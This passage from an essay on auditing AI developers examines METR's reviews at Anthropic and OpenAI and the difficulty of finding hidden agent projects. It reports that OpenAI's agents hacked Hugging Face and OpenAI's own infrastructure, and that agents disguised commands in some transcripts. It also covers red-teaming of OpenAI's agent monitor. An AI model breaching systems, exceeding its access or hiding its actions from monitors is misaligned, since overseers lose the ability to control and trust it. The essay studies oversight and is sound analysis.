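The public statement may have been accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's own analysis supported. Only someone who had seen both the public and private versions could tell, and METR had both because Anthropic supplied them. This is good evidence that an outsider can catch understatement by a cooperative company, but not that an outsider can catch a company that withholds the private version.

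Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid giving away secrets that would help its competitors move faster. The redactions limited what the public could check but not what METR could see. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which kinds of evidence it had to leave out, such as estimates of algorithmic progress.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Even a completed check would have sorted the computing only into those two categories, not by project, so a hidden agent project could have been counted in either.

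METR probably could not have found a project that nobody told it about. It saw enough data on training compute to be confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration. But an accurate compute total can include a secret training run, which would stay hidden unless someone broke the total down by job.

Interviews might have been METR's best chance of finding a hidden project. Suppose 20 of a company's 4,000 employees know about one. A reviewer who interviews 15 employees at random has about a 7% chance (1 − 0.995^15) of meeting at least one of the 20, and that person would still have to mention the project. METR instead chose people who could explain research speed, so its odds could have been better or worse.

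### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was shorter and narrower. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. The researchers were to answer seven specific questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes.

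OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), that report covers what happened before the attack and in the days after it. METR had not seen the report before publication and did not try to confirm it, so readers have only OpenAI's word for what happened in those periods.

The researchers worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. When METR noted in a draft that the first set of transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a fuller set. On that last visit, the researchers discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in the agents' plans, was the name of an agent heavily involved in organising the others. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying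 the extra data, without which the researchers could easily have published the mistake.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts were not fully trustworthy either. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised a command it ran, though only on a small scale. An auditor who relies on transcripts should therefore compare some of them with a separate record of the commands that the agents can't change.

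METR's data covered less than three weeks and came only from agents involved in one known break-in, so METR had almost no chance of finding a hidden project at OpenAI that was unrelated to that incident.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that to investigate such an incident thoroughly, independent investigators should be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. This access would help explain a known incident, but to find an unknown project, auditors would also need the company's chip bills, job logs and lists of credentials.

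Another METR exercise came closer to testing the controls that might expose a hidden agent. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI attacking the system that monitors its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this. Auditors could adapt the method by starting a harmless, undeclared agent, with the board committee's permission, and timing how long the company took to notice.

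### Working from the company's own list

In early 2026, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Each company was in the best position to know which models those were, so a company that wanted to hide its strongest model could have offered the next strongest, and METR would have had trouble detecting the substitution.

An auditor who examines the projects on a company's register will not find one that is missing from it, whether the auditor checks 50 of 400 projects or all 400. Financial auditors have a similar difficulty with debts that a company has left out of its accounts. They look for these debts in records from outside the accounts, such as confirmations from banks and bills the company paid after the year ended.

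An auditor of an AI developer can start with cloud bills, the payroll or the list of people who can start training runs, and trace each item back to a registered project. The auditor should choose which items to trace and get the bills directly from the cloud providers. The auditor should also choose whom to interview, because if managers nominate the interviewees, they probably won't include anyone who knows about a hidden project.

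### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

An auditor who annoys a company may not get hired again. Enron's auditor also earned millions of dollars for advice on the partnerships whose accounting it approved. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. They propose standard contracts, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies.

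METR takes no payment from the developers it assesses, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it accepts free use of their models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in the OpenAI inquiry. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners on risk assessments, and says they have also provided access for its other research.

METR depends on the companies' goodwill even without their money, because it has no right of access. In its report on OpenAI, METR said it worried that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. In November it noted that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that a member of its team at Anthropic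 had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and its social ties to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong ties of this kind, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts employees of AI developers.

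The charge that METR depends on Anthropic is only partly convincing. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's reports in both May and November, which a dependent reviewer would be unlikely to do. Gyges is more convincing about METR's lack of authority. METR could report that Anthropic had dropped the computing check, but it couldn't make the company carry it out.

A board committee could reduce these problems by choosing the auditor itself and appointing it for several years, with any early dismissal reported to the regulator. This would help most when the chief executive is hiding something from the board. If the directors are hiding it too, someone outside the company has to appoint the auditor. For example, developers could pay into a common fund and let a regulator assign the auditors, but the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

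### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, formally named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt internal controls and have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls worked. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the reports of both internal and external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

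The accord is voluntary. Its scope and enforcement were unclear when the companies signed it, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. No date is set for the auditors to finish.

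The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will check. Each company could also write standards that don't require a complete list of its internal projects. An auditor could then truthfully report that every control was working while a hidden agent ran. Directors can require more in the auditor's contract now. The most useful addition would be a yearly comparison of the company's computing use with its register of projects.

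### Access like an employee's

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every leading developer give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access". As Gyges quotes the proposal, the evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team such access. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic believes evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, so it matters how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

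*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the access Anthropic gives METR. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

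These terms are better than those METR had for its November assessment, which began in August and let Anthropic redact anything non-public. People who stay for months also hear things that visitors don't, such as passing remarks like the one that alerted an OpenAI director to the GPT-4 test in India. Staff may be cautious, though, after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who said that talking to METR was his job.

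Giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee is not enough to find a project that the company hides from its employees. If executives have hidden an agent from the safety team, evaluators who use that team's tools will probably miss it too. The company may also be able to see which files the evaluators open on its laptops, which could warn the people hiding the project that the evaluators are close to finding it.

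Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because bank inspectors can legally demand records and a bank can't remove them. To match that power, an evaluator would need a contractual right to the bills, job logs and credentials, and a way to report any refusal directly to the board committee.

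### Trade secrets and refusals

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Anthropic points out that some safety information would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Each evaluator with broad access is one more person a spy could bribe or hack.

These are strong reasons not to publish the information, but weaker reasons to withhold it from an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could summarise it for them. Reading on site would expose concealment better, since a summary could leave out the one entry that mattered. Brundage and colleagues would also give the board the full, unredacted audit report, even when the public sees a shortened one.

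Computing records are the hardest case, because auditors need them to look for large hidden projects and the company considers them sensitive. But auditors could do most of this search using dates, amounts, accounts and code numbers, without seeing any training methods.

If a company still refuses, the auditor can draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as evidence that the records would have been damaging. This evidence is weaker the more often honest companies also refuse. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the records would reveal a hidden project, and that companies refuse 60% of the time when they have one and 30% of the time when they don't. A refusal then raises the chance only to about 4%. If the auditor offers to read the records on site and copy nothing, honest companies might refuse only 3% of the time. If companies with a hidden project still refused 60% of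 the time, a refusal would raise the chance to about 29%.

An auditor should therefore propose the safest practical form of access before drawing strong conclusions from a refusal. Whatever the reason for the refusal, the auditor can list the missing records and decline to conclude that the company has declared all its projects, much as a financial auditor declines to approve accounts without enough evidence.

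By this reasoning, Anthropic's decision to drop METR's computing check is weak evidence of concealment, because the company openly treats such information as commercially sensitive. Its directors can ask for the same breakdown themselves, so they don't need to infer anything from the decision.
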